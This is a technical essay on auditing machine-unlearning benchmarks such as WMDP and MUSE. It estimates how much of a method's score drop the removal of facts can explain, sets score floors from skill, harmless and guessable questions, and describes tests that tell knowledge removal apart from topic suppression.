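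Four of the five matches were accidental. In one, an everyday adjective in the answer matched the first letters of an adverb in a passage on an unrelated kind of attack. In another, the matching word appeared only inside web addresses. In the third, the matching word had different meanings in the question and the document, and it also appeared in a wrong option, so finding it could not have favored the right answer. The fourth question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out instead of recalling. The fifth match was better because the answer was a software setup command and the document showed the same command with a different option. Hu and colleagues call this match analogical, meaning that the document contains a related pattern but not the answer.

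From this they estimate that the corpus actually covers 10–15% of the cyber questions. The arithmetic is slightly off, since a fifth of 46.1% is 9%, but the bigger problem is the sample of five questions. Even if they had been drawn at random, one success in five would give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true rate. Multiplying by 46.1% puts coverage between 0.2% and 33%. If a related pattern doesn't count as an answer, the result is zero in five, and coverage could still be as high as 24%.

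The five were not drawn at random either. They are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so they seem to come from the start of the question file, and neighboring questions may be similar. If Hu and colleagues had read 200 randomly chosen matches and found the same one-in-five rate, they could have estimated that matched questions whose answers are in the forget documents make up 7–12% of the benchmark.

The method could also have missed real coverage. Hu and colleagues call 46.1% an upper bound, but an answer consisting only of short words, a number or an abbreviation can never match under the seven-character rule, even if a document states it outright. They also show only one document for each match. If that match is accidental, one of the other 999 documents might still answer the question. I suspect these omissions matter less than the accidental matches, but the audit has no data on them.

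Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of the biology matches. The 92.9% figure is weak evidence of coverage by itself, because the biology corpus has about 150 million tokens and almost any long word from the subject will be somewhere in it. A better reason to expect high coverage in biology is that the corpus includes the papers the question writers worked from, but that does not measure the coverage.

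### The largest drop that removal can explain

Even a rough coverage figure limits how much of a falling score removal can account for. Let $p$ be the coverage, $a$ the model's accuracy on covered questions before unlearning, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then $pa + (1-p)b$. Perfect removal of the covered facts, and nothing else, leaves the model guessing on the covered questions, so its accuracy becomes $0.25p + (1-p)b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

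$$\text{largest drop} = p\,(a - 0.25)$$

Zephyr-7B scored 44% on the cyber questions before unlearning, and guessing would score 25%. If the forget documents contain the answers to 15% of the questions, and unlearning reduces the model to guessing on only those, the possible drop depends on how well it did on them before. If they were no easier than the other questions, the score could fall by at most 0.15 × 0.19, or 2.9 points. If the model had answered all of them correctly, the score would fall by 0.15 × 0.75, or 11.3 points. RMU lowered the score by 15.8 points, which is more than either figure.

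The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage. The last column assumes that the model did as well on the covered questions as its overall score of 44% allows. Its values stop rising at 19 points because a model that scores at least 25% on the uncovered questions can lose at most 19 points.

| Coverage | Largest drop if covered questions were as easy as the rest | Largest drop if they were as easy as possible |
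|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 46% | 8.7 | 19.0 |
| 83% | 15.8 | 19.0 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 19.0 |

If the 10–15% estimate is right, removal cannot explain all of RMU's effect on the cyber questions, however well the model knew the covered answers. At least 4.5 points must have come from something else, and more likely about 13. But five inspected matches are too few to rule out coverage of 33%, and at that level removal could explain the whole drop if the model had scored about 73% on covered questions and 30% on the others. Some gap is likely, though one that wide seems unlikely. Facts that appear in a sample of GitHub text are probably common elsewhere too, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question much better when many training documents are relevant to it. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model from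 2022, rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents went from ten to ten thousand.

Once the covered questions are known, an auditor can easily resolve this gap by running the original model on them to measure $a$. If $a$ is near 44%, an error of five points in coverage changes the largest drop by only about one point, so a sample of 200 questions is enough to estimate coverage.

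The formula rests on three further assumptions. The first is that a model without the fact scores 25%. It may score more if it can rule out options by other means, which would make the drop from removal smaller. This is a real concern in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The drop would be larger if training taught the model to avoid the right answer, which could push accuracy below 25%. The second assumption is that removing covered facts doesn't change accuracy on the uncovered questions, although some of those may depend on the removed facts. The third is that the auditor has found all the covered questions.

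SHRED's much smaller drop, 3 to 5 points, fits the low estimate. At 15% coverage, removal alone would produce a drop of this size if the model had scored between 45% and 58% on the covered questions. Hu and colleagues present this agreement as support for their estimate, but the support is weak because a method that failed to forget much would produce a small drop at any coverage. They also report that SHRED lowered MMLU accuracy somewhat in these runs, so part of the 3 to 5 points may be general damage.

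The bound is much less conclusive in biology. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 32.5 points, from 63.7%. If coverage were 92.9% and the covered questions were typical, removal could explain up to 36 points. If only a fifth of the biology matches were real, as in the cyber sample, removal could explain about 7 points, or 14 if the model had known every covered answer. Until someone checks a random sample of biology questions against the papers, removal could account for the whole drop or for less than half of it.

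### Coverage is not provenance

A forget corpus may contain a fact that the model learned from other documents. A model that can state the melting point of beeswax probably learned it from encyclopedias, candle-making forums and shop listings. The journal article that a developer uses to make the model forget it may not have been in the training data. Whether the forget corpus contains a fact (coverage) is therefore a separate question from which training documents the model learned it from (provenance).

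Hu and colleagues conflate whether the forget corpus contains the tested knowledge with whether models learned it there. They say WMDP assumes that models acquired this knowledge from the forget corpus, and they object that much of it came from elsewhere. Li and colleagues don't make that assumption. They describe the forget corpora only as approximating the material that WMDP tests. The keyword audit couldn't have shown where a model learned something, because it doesn't examine the model's training data.

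The limited evidence suggests that most well-known facts have many sources. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each trivia question in five large text collections, including Wikipedia and several web crawls. Questions with many relevant documents in one collection tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many such documents, which supports the view that the model had learned the answers from them. The deletion removed about 30% of the training text. Most of that text was surely irrelevant, given how many matching documents turned out not to contain the answer, but deleting one article per fact would hardly have had the same effect.

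*Deep Ignorance* provides similar evidence for the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents that might teach hazardous biology. They used the forget corpus only to list suspicious terms, then dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. On 868 of the biology questions, chosen because other models could not guess the answer from the options alone, accuracy was 35.4% with the filter and 43.0% without it. The forget corpus itself would amount to about 0.03% of the models' 550 billion training tokens. The filter was deliberately too broad, so not every document it removed contains answers, but it removed far more than the 24,453 documents in the forget corpus.

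They then trained the filtered models on the biology forget corpus for two passes, as an attacker might. The models still learned little of the missing knowledge. Either the corpus lacks many of the answers or two passes are too few to teach them. The second explanation fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about repetition, so a model's failure to learn from a corpus is weak evidence that the corpus lacks the answers.

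The bound on the explainable drop holds wherever the model learned the facts, because a method that trains on a passage about beeswax can target the facts in it even if the model learned them elsewhere. The source does matter when the unlearned model is compared with one retrained without the forget documents. The retrained model would learn most of the same facts from other text, so its score might hardly fall, even if the forget documents contain every answer.

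Unlearning may also be harder when the forget documents leave out some of the text the model learned from. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reports that models could often still answer questions about facts from their original training, with a best word overlap above 0.80 across repeated attempts. The best overlap was only about 0.60 for TOFU's invented authors, where the forget data contain everything the model read about them. The paper attributes the lower overlap to having the full source text. But the model learned TOFU's facts in a brief extra round of training, which may also have made them easier to remove.

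### Writing the questions from the corpus

An auditor who finds low coverage can write new questions from the forget corpus, which ensures that coverage is high. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called LUCID. LUCID first turns the forget and retain corpora into knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "beeswax – melting point – 63 °C". It then deletes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph, since the model is supposed to keep those. Finally, it gives each remaining fact and its source passage to a language model, which writes questions whose answers are in the passage.

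Jiang and colleagues applied LUCID to the news articles and Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark. It extracted 24,763 facts from the news forget text and 41,123 from the books. About a third of the facts in each set also appeared in the retain text. LUCID produced 69,609 news questions and 111,855 book questions from the remaining facts, roughly four per fact.

They also report a figure they call coverage, but they use the term for the share of facts in the corpus that the benchmark's questions test. MUSE's original questions tested 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the book facts. A benchmark can have full coverage in the sense used for WMDP, meaning the corpus contains the answer to every question, and still test almost none of the facts in it.

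Unlearning removed a smaller share of the model's complete answers on the larger exam. Before unlearning, the model gave complete answers to 33 of the 100 original news questions. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on the retain text reduced that to 18, a fall of 45%. On the LUCID questions, the number fell from 4,688 to 3,702, or only 21%. Jiang and colleagues emphasize that LUCID finds over a hundred times as many remembered facts, but this is unsurprising with about 700 times as many questions, and the smaller percentage fall is more informative.

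Deleting the facts that appeared in both the forget and retain text cut the number of news questions by 45% and the number of apparent failures to forget by more than 70%. Many of those failures were therefore on facts that the model was also being trained to keep. Anyone measuring WMDP coverage should search the retain corpus for the answers as well, and report separately any question whose answer is in both corpora.

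LUCID's questions need checking before anyone relies on them. When Jiang and colleagues reviewed 100 passages from each source by hand, 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The answers were faithful to the source 91% of the time for news and 84% for books. LUCID also detects a shared fact only if both graphs express it identically, so it will miss some. The cyber forget corpus would probably be harder than either source, because much of it is code and procedure, which are hard to express as two things and a relation. For such text, writing questions directly from passages, as O'Brien and colleagues did with abstracts, may work better.

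The auditor should also run the original model on the new questions and set aside those it gets wrong. When only complete answers counted as correct, the MUSE model answered just 6.7% of the LUCID news questions correctly before unlearning, so an unlearning method had no complete answer to remove for the other 93%.

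## Finding the lowest score that removal could produce

The usual target for an unlearned model on WMDP is 25%, the score of blind guessing. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives this as the chance level and counts lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also treats lower accuracy as a stronger effect. But removing facts would lower the score to 25% only if every question depended on a removed fact and the model had no other way to find the answer, and many WMDP questions don't meet that condition.

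Some of them test a skill, such as reading code. Some ask for harmless knowledge that the model should keep, and some have options that give the answer away. Since a model should still be able to answer these after correct removal, there is a lowest score that removal alone could produce, the score floor:

$$\text{floor} = s\,a + (1-s)\times 0.25$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions the model should still be able to answer after removal, and $a$ is the accuracy it should have on them. For skills and harmless knowledge, $a$ is the original model's accuracy. For guessable questions, it is the accuracy of a model that lacks the knowledge, which is harder to find out.

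Suppose the beekeeping exam has 200 questions and the forget corpus contains every beekeeping fact it tests. Forty of the questions show a table of hive weights and ask, for example, which colony lost the most honey in March. The model gets 80% of these right, and should still do so after forgetting everything about bees. On the other 160 it can then only guess, which gets 25% right. The floor is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 36%. A model that scores 25% on the exam has probably lost the ability to read a table, at least when the table is about bees.

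Gaps in the forget corpus raise the floor further, but the calculations below ignore them, so the results apply even to an ideal corpus.

### Skills that no document contains

The 881 WMDP cyber questions that test skills make up 44% of the set. Li and colleagues report that 300 of them involve reviewing a function and 298 involve dissecting a network packet. Subtracting these from the total leaves 283 that involve reviewing assembly code (machine instructions in readable form). The model has to work out the answers from the code or data in front of it, so a method that removed every fact in the forget corpus would leave this ability in place.

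If Zephyr-7B scored 44% on these questions, as it did on the whole cyber set, the floor is 0.443 × 0.44 + 0.557 × 0.25, or about 33%. The table compares floors calculated this way with the 2024 RMU scores and the scores of two methods from 2026. One is PINT, which Shkabrii and colleagues ran with a target of 25%. The other, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

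| Model and method | Cyber score before | Cyber score after | Floor if skills survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 44.0 | 28.2 | 33.4 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 49.7 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 52.0 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, activation redirection | 43.1 | 26.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, PINT | 53.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 |

All five results are 5 to 10 points below the floor, but the floor depends on the assumed accuracy on the skill questions. A small model may well be worse at reading assembly code than at recalling facts about common tools. If Zephyr was only guessing on the skill questions, it had no skill to preserve and the floor is 25%. RMU's 28.2% is below the floor if Zephyr originally scored more than about 32% on those questions. Luck on the other 1,106 questions could move the total by about 1.4 points either way, so RMU's score is clearly below the floor only if Zephyr's skill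 accuracy was above 35%. Running the original model separately on the 881 skill questions would measure that accuracy.

Whether the model should still be able to answer these questions depends on the developer's goal. Li and colleagues particularly emphasize the stage of an attack where someone finds a weakness and builds a tool to exploit it, because it is often the hardest. The skill questions belong to that stage, so a developer who wants the model to be useless for the whole field would count a lower score on them as a success. *Gated Activation Redirection* seems to take this view, since it describes WMDP as a test of capability suppression. But programmers use the same skill to debug ordinary software, so this developer should also report how well the model reads harmless code. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) wanted to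 test the removal of facts, and they left skill-based questions out of their filtered set, WMDP-Deduped.

### Harmless questions on a hazardous exam

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used the harmless questions in the cyber set to calculate the lowest score that removal could produce. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to process a harmful instruction as if it were a harmless one. They rated a sample of 128 cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Some of these were about everyday command-line tasks, such as compressing a file.

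Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cyber set before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Easley and Farquhar consider 58% a conservative assumption because the harmless questions tend to be basic, and the model got all three of their published examples right. If it knew the answers to all 20, the floor would be 37%. They therefore regard roughly 30–37% as the lowest score that unlearning should produce.

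The true range is wider, because a sample of 128 questions is small. In the sample, 16% of the questions were harmless, but the share in the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put the lowest score that removal could produce between about 28% and 42%. Other raters might also classify some questions differently, since attackers also use ordinary skills such as compressing files.

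LIRA lowered the score to 37%, which Easley and Farquhar call optimal forgetting. This is at the top of their range, so it is optimal only if the original model could correctly answer nearly all the harmless questions. RMU lowered the same model's score by 24 points, to about 34%, which is also in the range, but the RMU model often produced nonsense strings when it had to write its own answers. So a score in the range doesn't establish that the removal was correct. A better check would be to compare the original and unlearned models on the harmless questions alone.

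For Zephyr-7B, the same share of harmless questions gives a floor of 28%, almost exactly its score after RMU, if the model did no better on those questions than on the rest. If it scored 80% on the harmless questions, the floor would be 34%.

An auditor who combines these floors must count each question once, since a harmless question can also test a skill. If the two groups did not overlap, removal should leave 60% of the cyber questions unaffected, and Zephyr's floor would be about 36%.

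### Answers that the options give away

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that always choosing the longest option gets 42% of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues put the figure at 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Both figures are higher than Zephyr's 31.2% after RMU, even though the rule involves no biology. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually correct. Farrell and colleagues found that a small model, Gemma-2b-it, chose "All of the above" even when they moved it to the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

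Farrell and colleagues then tested how often this model needed to see the question to answer correctly. Four options can appear in 24 different orders, and Gemma-2b-it answered 172 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly in every order. When shown only the options for those 172, it still picked the right answer in all 24 orders for 39 of them, or 23%. When they required correct answers in only 20 orders, the number rose to 72, or 42%. Some of these may be luck, because a model that tends to pick the same option in any order will sometimes pick the right one. But removing the fact behind the question would not necessarily change that tendency, so the model could still answer correctly.

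There is less evidence for the cyber questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after an unlearned model was retrained. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy (52%) and for 1 of the other 7 (14%). These are too few questions to establish a pattern.

General knowledge can raise the score too. A model that has lost the melting point of beeswax may still know that beekeepers melt wax over hot water, and so rule out 103 °C. If it could rule out one wrong option on every question, it would score 33% by guessing among the other three. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

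An auditor can measure guessing directly when the facts are invented, by testing a model that never learned them. Easley and Farquhar did this with TOFU's invented authors, using six-option questions, where chance is 17%. Gemma 2 9B scored over 63% without any training on the invented authors. Many of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, one question asked how a novelist drew on her Chilean background, and only the right option fitted that background. Easley and Farquhar dropped the guessable questions before testing any unlearning method.

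### A measured floor for biology

Measuring guessing on WMDP takes more work because its facts are real and appear in most models' training data. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues built a subset of the biology questions that is harder to guess, and trained models on text after filtering out likely sources of hazardous biology.

To build the subset, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options for all 1,273 questions without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. They removed the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868. If the models had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. Memorized test answers are unlikely to explain the rest, because Llama 3.3's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP was released.

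The next table gives the percent accuracy of three of the paper's models on each set. The weak filter worked like the strong one in the main training stage, but in the final stage it used a second program to review documents that contained suspicious terms and let some back in.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
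| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

(The paper gives slightly different figures for the last column elsewhere.)

Dropping the guessable questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points, so the smaller set is a stricter test. The filtered models still scored about 34% on it, so 25% isn't the right target. They may have learned some hazardous knowledge that got past the filters. Some guessable questions also remain, because a question stayed in the set if any of the three models missed it.

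The 405 guessable questions also measure knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the others. If models were relying only on clues in the wording, accuracy on the guessable questions should have dropped much less. A likely explanation is that a model that knows the subject can often tell which of the four options states something true, even without seeing the question. An auditor should keep both sets and report their scores separately.

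For biology, the closest we have to a measurement of the lowest score that removal could produce comes from models trained with most of the hazardous text filtered out. They still scored about 40% on all 1,273 questions, while Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% and Yi-34B scored 30.7% after RMU. This suggests that RMU did more than remove knowledge, but the comparison is rough because the models differ, and any hazardous text that got past the filters would make 40% too high an estimate.

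O'Brien and colleagues also ran a comparison on their own models that avoids the first problem. They applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, to the unfiltered model. This model scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the 868 questions. But it scored slightly higher than them when the list of options was hidden and the probability it gave to each answer was compared separately. The strongly filtered model scored 24.4% on that second test, which is chance. So on the four-choice test, the model trained on the hazardous text appeared to have less hazardous knowledge than models trained on much less of that text.

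### Below the floor, and below 25%

A score below the floor shows that the model lost something besides the targeted facts, if the floor is estimated accurately and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The model may have lost a skill or some harmless knowledge, or it may have stopped using clues in the options. Comparing its accuracy on each group of surviving questions before and after unlearning would show which. The targeted facts may be gone as well, but the low score is no longer good evidence of that.

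A score a little below 25% can be luck. A score below about 22.6% on the biology set or 23.1% on the cyber set is unlikely to be luck, and the model is somehow avoiding right answers. The cause can be trivial. A model that never chose the longest option and picked at random among the other three would score 18–19% on the biology questions without using any knowledge of biology. A preference for one letter can have the same effect if that letter is correct less than a quarter of the time. Farrell and colleagues found that Gemma-2b-it answered A on 62% of the biology questions after RMU, up from 25% before.

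The model may also still have information about the right answer and have learned to avoid it. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, whatever the true answer was. A model that avoids right answers because they are right fails this standard, since its errors depend on the fact it was supposed to lose. Someone who noticed the pattern could use those errors to narrow down the answer.

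Asking each question with its options in all 24 orders separates some of these cases. A model that always answers A gets exactly 6 of 24 right, because the correct option comes first in a quarter of the orders. Random guessing also gives 6 on average. If the average over many questions is well below 6, the model is avoiding right answers because of what the options contain. The auditor can check whether it is just avoiding long options.

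A score near zero on a single question is less informative, because the model may consistently choose one wrong answer. When Farrell and colleagues suppressed one biology-related feature of Gemma-2b-it's activations, the model went from over 99% confidence in the right option on one question to over 99% in a wrong one. They leave open whether a consistent wrong answer is better or worse than guessing.

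An auditor should also check what a very low score measures before interpreting it. *RepSelect* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP biology fell from 0.495 to 0.000 after unlearning. The table calls this score accuracy, but the paper's appendix defines it as the average probability the model gives to the words of the correct answer. That measure has no chance level of 25%, and a model that had simply lost the facts could score close to zero. If the score were four-choice accuracy, 0.000 would mean that the model avoided essentially every right answer.

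## Testing whether a whole topic was suppressed

A model can score near chance on hazard questions and keep a steady MMLU score without losing any facts. The activation redirection in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on the WMDP cyber questions and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point, but left every fact the model had learned in its weights. RMU changes the weights but produces similar scores, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell whether it removed facts or made the model fail on the whole subject.

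Four tests can supply that evidence. The two easier ones are to ask the unlearned model harmless questions about the topic and to ask it hazard questions whose answers are not in the forget corpus. The other two require repeating the unlearning, once with far fewer documents and once with documents that cover the topic but lack the tested facts.

### Harmless questions on the topic

A method that removed only hazardous facts would leave introductory knowledge intact. In Li and colleagues' 2024 results, RMU also lowered accuracy on introductory questions about topics close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Accuracy fell much less in the wider subjects, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and from 50% to 49% in college computer science.

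Starting scores differed across these question sets, so the table shows what percentage of its accuracy above chance (25%) each of the three models lost. In virology, for example, Zephyr started 27.4 points above chance and lost 26.5 of them, or 97%. A figure above 100 means that the model ended below chance, and a negative figure means that it improved.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
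|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84 | 89 | 82 |
| MMLU virology | 97 | 108 | 63 |
| MMLU college biology | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| WMDP cyber | 83 | 84 | 79 |
| MMLU computer security | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| MMLU college computer science | 4 | 16 | −8 |

Two of the three models lost at least as large a share of their introductory virology as of their hazardous biology. MMLU has only 166 virology questions and 100 on computer security, so any of these shares could be off by 20 points or more. The contrast with the college subjects is still too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much" and blame the Wikitext retain corpus.

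This is good evidence of harm to ordinary users and slightly weaker evidence of topic suppression. A research paper on a virus often restates textbook facts in its opening paragraphs. If the forget papers contain the answer to an MMLU question, even a method that removed only what the papers state would remove that answer. The auditor should therefore search the forget text for the answers to the harmless questions as well, and give most weight to the questions whose answers don't appear there.

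### How far from the target the losses reach

MMLU's subjects are too broad to show where the losses stop. Peleg and colleagues built a finer scale called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events). For each of four topics, it sorts harmless questions into 16 tiers by how close they are to the facts being removed. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 has questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and the outer ones cover other accidents and space missions. A separate set of questions uses words from the topic in unrelated senses, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

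The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after three unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget answers relative to the original model. Unlike gradient difference, it pushes less strongly as that probability falls. The questions are open-ended, so guessing would give an accuracy close to zero.

| Questions | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
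|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0, the shuttle itself | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Tiers 1–5 | 36 | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 48 | 19 | 38 | 45 |
| Topic words in other senses | 70 | 42 | 58 | 56 |

NPO's effect looks like topic suppression that fades with distance. It lost 64% of the original accuracy in tier 0, 42% in tiers 1–5 and 20% beyond that. Gradient difference lost about 60% even in the outer tiers, which looks more like general damage. RMU wiped out accuracy in tier 0 and barely affected the other tiers, but it did worse on questions that happened to contain a word from the topic. For example, when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

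The sharp difference between RMU's results on tier 0 and tier 1 probably comes from the training data. The retain questions in this experiment came from tiers 1–5, so they covered nearby knowledge but not the shuttle itself. When Peleg and colleagues trained with SUITE's retain questions, which include tier 0, average accuracy on harmless questions rose from 24% to 45% for gradient difference and from 47% to 50% for RMU, compared with 51% for the original model. Even with these questions, the RMU model still revealed each of the 25 disaster facts under at least one phrasing.

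RippleBench, the set of Wikipedia questions graded by distance from the WMDP biology topics, gives similar curves for a hazardous subject. Rinberg and colleagues found that gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering, lowered accuracy at every distance. With ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it were a novice in the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. The curves were nearly identical when the researchers repeated the work on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so testing a method on a small model may show how widely its effects will spread on a larger one. Automatic distances need checking by hand. The nearest articles to Agent Orange, the herbicide, included blood oranges and the color orange, and unrelated articles like these make suppression look milder than it is.

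### Questions the forget corpus can't answer

The second test compares covered and uncovered hazard questions. If unlearning suppressed the whole topic, both groups should lose about the same share of their accuracy above chance.

WMDP's cyber set suits this test because its forget documents seem to contain only 10–15% of the answers, by the SHRED audit's rough estimate. Suppose an auditor checks 400 random questions and finds 60 covered and 340 uncovered, and that accuracy in both groups falls from 44% to 25%. The measured fall on the uncovered questions would be accurate to within about seven points, enough to show that a 19-point fall is real. On the 60 covered questions it could be off by 17 points, too much for a useful comparison. To get more covered questions, the auditor would do better to write new ones from the forget documents than to keep checking existing ones.

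Covered questions may also be easier than the rest. One remedy is to keep only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The removal explanation then predicts that, after unlearning, the model will still answer nearly all the uncovered ones correctly.

Losses on uncovered questions can also be spillover from similar facts in the corpus. *RepSelect* computed the change to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B that would make it forget that Paris is the capital of France, and compared it with the change for other facts. The overlap was 84% for facts about other capitals and 7–10% for facts like "water contains hydrogen". Making the model forget the fact about Paris would thus probably also damage its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, while its knowledge of French rivers might survive.

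Choosing uncovered questions of many forms can help the auditor distinguish topic suppression from spillover between similar facts. In the beekeeping exam, suppose the forget corpus gives the melting point of beeswax. If the model fails only on the melting points of other waxes, that would suggest spillover. If it also fails a question about who invented the movable-frame hive, topic suppression is more likely.

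### Shrinking the forget corpus

If unlearning works by removing the facts in the forget documents, using fewer documents should remove fewer facts. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Zephyr-7B in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. (A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.) They note that the standard RMU run uses only the first 600 documents in each corpus, so they treated those 600 as the full set. Even that full set covers only about 2.5% of the 24,453 biology papers.

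They drew random samples of 60, 30 and 6 documents from the 600. They trained on the full set once and on the samples 10, 20 and 100 times respectively, so every run had 600 document readings of forget training and only the number of different documents changed. The table shows percent accuracy after RMU, averaged over five random draws for the samples.

| Forget documents | Biology | MMLU after biology run | Cyber | MMLU after cyber run |
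|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 58.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| 600 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 26.4 | 57.9 |
| 60 | 27.6 | 56.7 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| 30 | 28.0 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 57.9 |

Pal and colleagues found that unlearning with 30 documents worked about as well as with the full set of 600. In biology, the error rate was 72.0% with 30 documents and 69.5% with the full set. In cyber, the rates were 73.3% and 73.6%. Even six documents came close after more than 70 passes, but a single pass over a small sample had much less effect. NPO needed about 30 documents to match its result with the full set. Choosing documents by more elaborate criteria, such as how well the model seemed to have memorized them, rarely beat picking them at random.

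Thirty papers seem too few to contain the tested facts. The biology score fell by 36.7 points. For removal to explain that drop, the formula for the largest explainable drop implies that the papers would have to answer at least 49% of the questions, even if the model had known every one of those answers. That is about 620 questions, or 21 per paper. For the cyber result, 30 documents would have to answer at least 24% of the questions, but all 1,000 together may answer only 10–15%. Every draw left the model close to guessing, so each set of 30 biology papers would have to contain over 90% of the tested answers that the model originally knew.

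Pal and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains the effect. If the forget documents closely resemble one another, a few can stand in for the rest, and the effect should shrink when the documents are more varied. The papers might repeat the same tested facts, in which case a small sample could contain most of the answers. They might also share a vocabulary and style. Then any 30 papers would identify the topic equally well, and the result would be topic suppression.

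Their keyword experiments favor shared vocabulary. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry or disease, and found that a random 5% of the documents contained only about 14% of the distinct keywords in the full set. A document can hardly state a fact without naming its subject, so most of the more specialized facts must have been missing. (The exam may favor the more common terms, which would make this less decisive.)

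Pal and colleagues then ran RMU for 300 passes on the keywords alone, in their original order with all other words deleted. This caused most of the drop in biology accuracy that the full documents caused. A list of keywords contains few facts. For example, "Beeswax melts at about 63 °C" might shrink to "beeswax", which leaves out the answer. But if the answer is itself a technical term, it can still appear right after its subject in the list. Shuffling the keywords across documents would separate the two.

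Their results on the MUSE benchmark are even harder to explain by repeated facts, because part of the test asks the model to continue passages from the Harry Potter books word for word. The model scored 99.6 before unlearning and 4.0 after RMU on a random 5% of the text. A model trained without the forget text scored 14.3. Most of the tested passages can't have been in the 5%, and novels rarely repeat whole passages. General damage accounts for some of this, since the score on questions the model should still answer fell from 67.0 to 54.6. Even so, the model lost much that the 5% did not contain.

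None of this proves that the WMDP papers lack the answers, but an auditor could check by reading them. At roughly 6,000 tokens each, 30 papers are about the length of a long novel, and six would take a day or two to read. To distinguish between the two kinds of redundancy, the auditor would also need a run on forget text with the answers deleted.

### Replacing the forget text

For that run, the auditor picks half of the covered questions at random and deletes every passage in the forget corpus that answers any of them. This removes all copies of a repeated fact, so repetition no longer matters. The auditor replaces the deleted passages with other text on the same subject, after searching it to make sure it doesn't contain the answers either. The auditor then applies the same unlearning method to the original model and scores both halves, which should be equally difficult because the split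 is random.

Running the method on text from an unrelated subject also helps. The table shows what each explanation predicts for 100 beekeeping questions. The answers all appear in the original articles, and the model gets 65% of the questions right before unlearning.

| Forget text | Knowledge removal | Topic suppression | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beekeeping articles | 25 | 25 | 25 |
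| Beekeeping articles without the answers | 65 | 25 | 25 |
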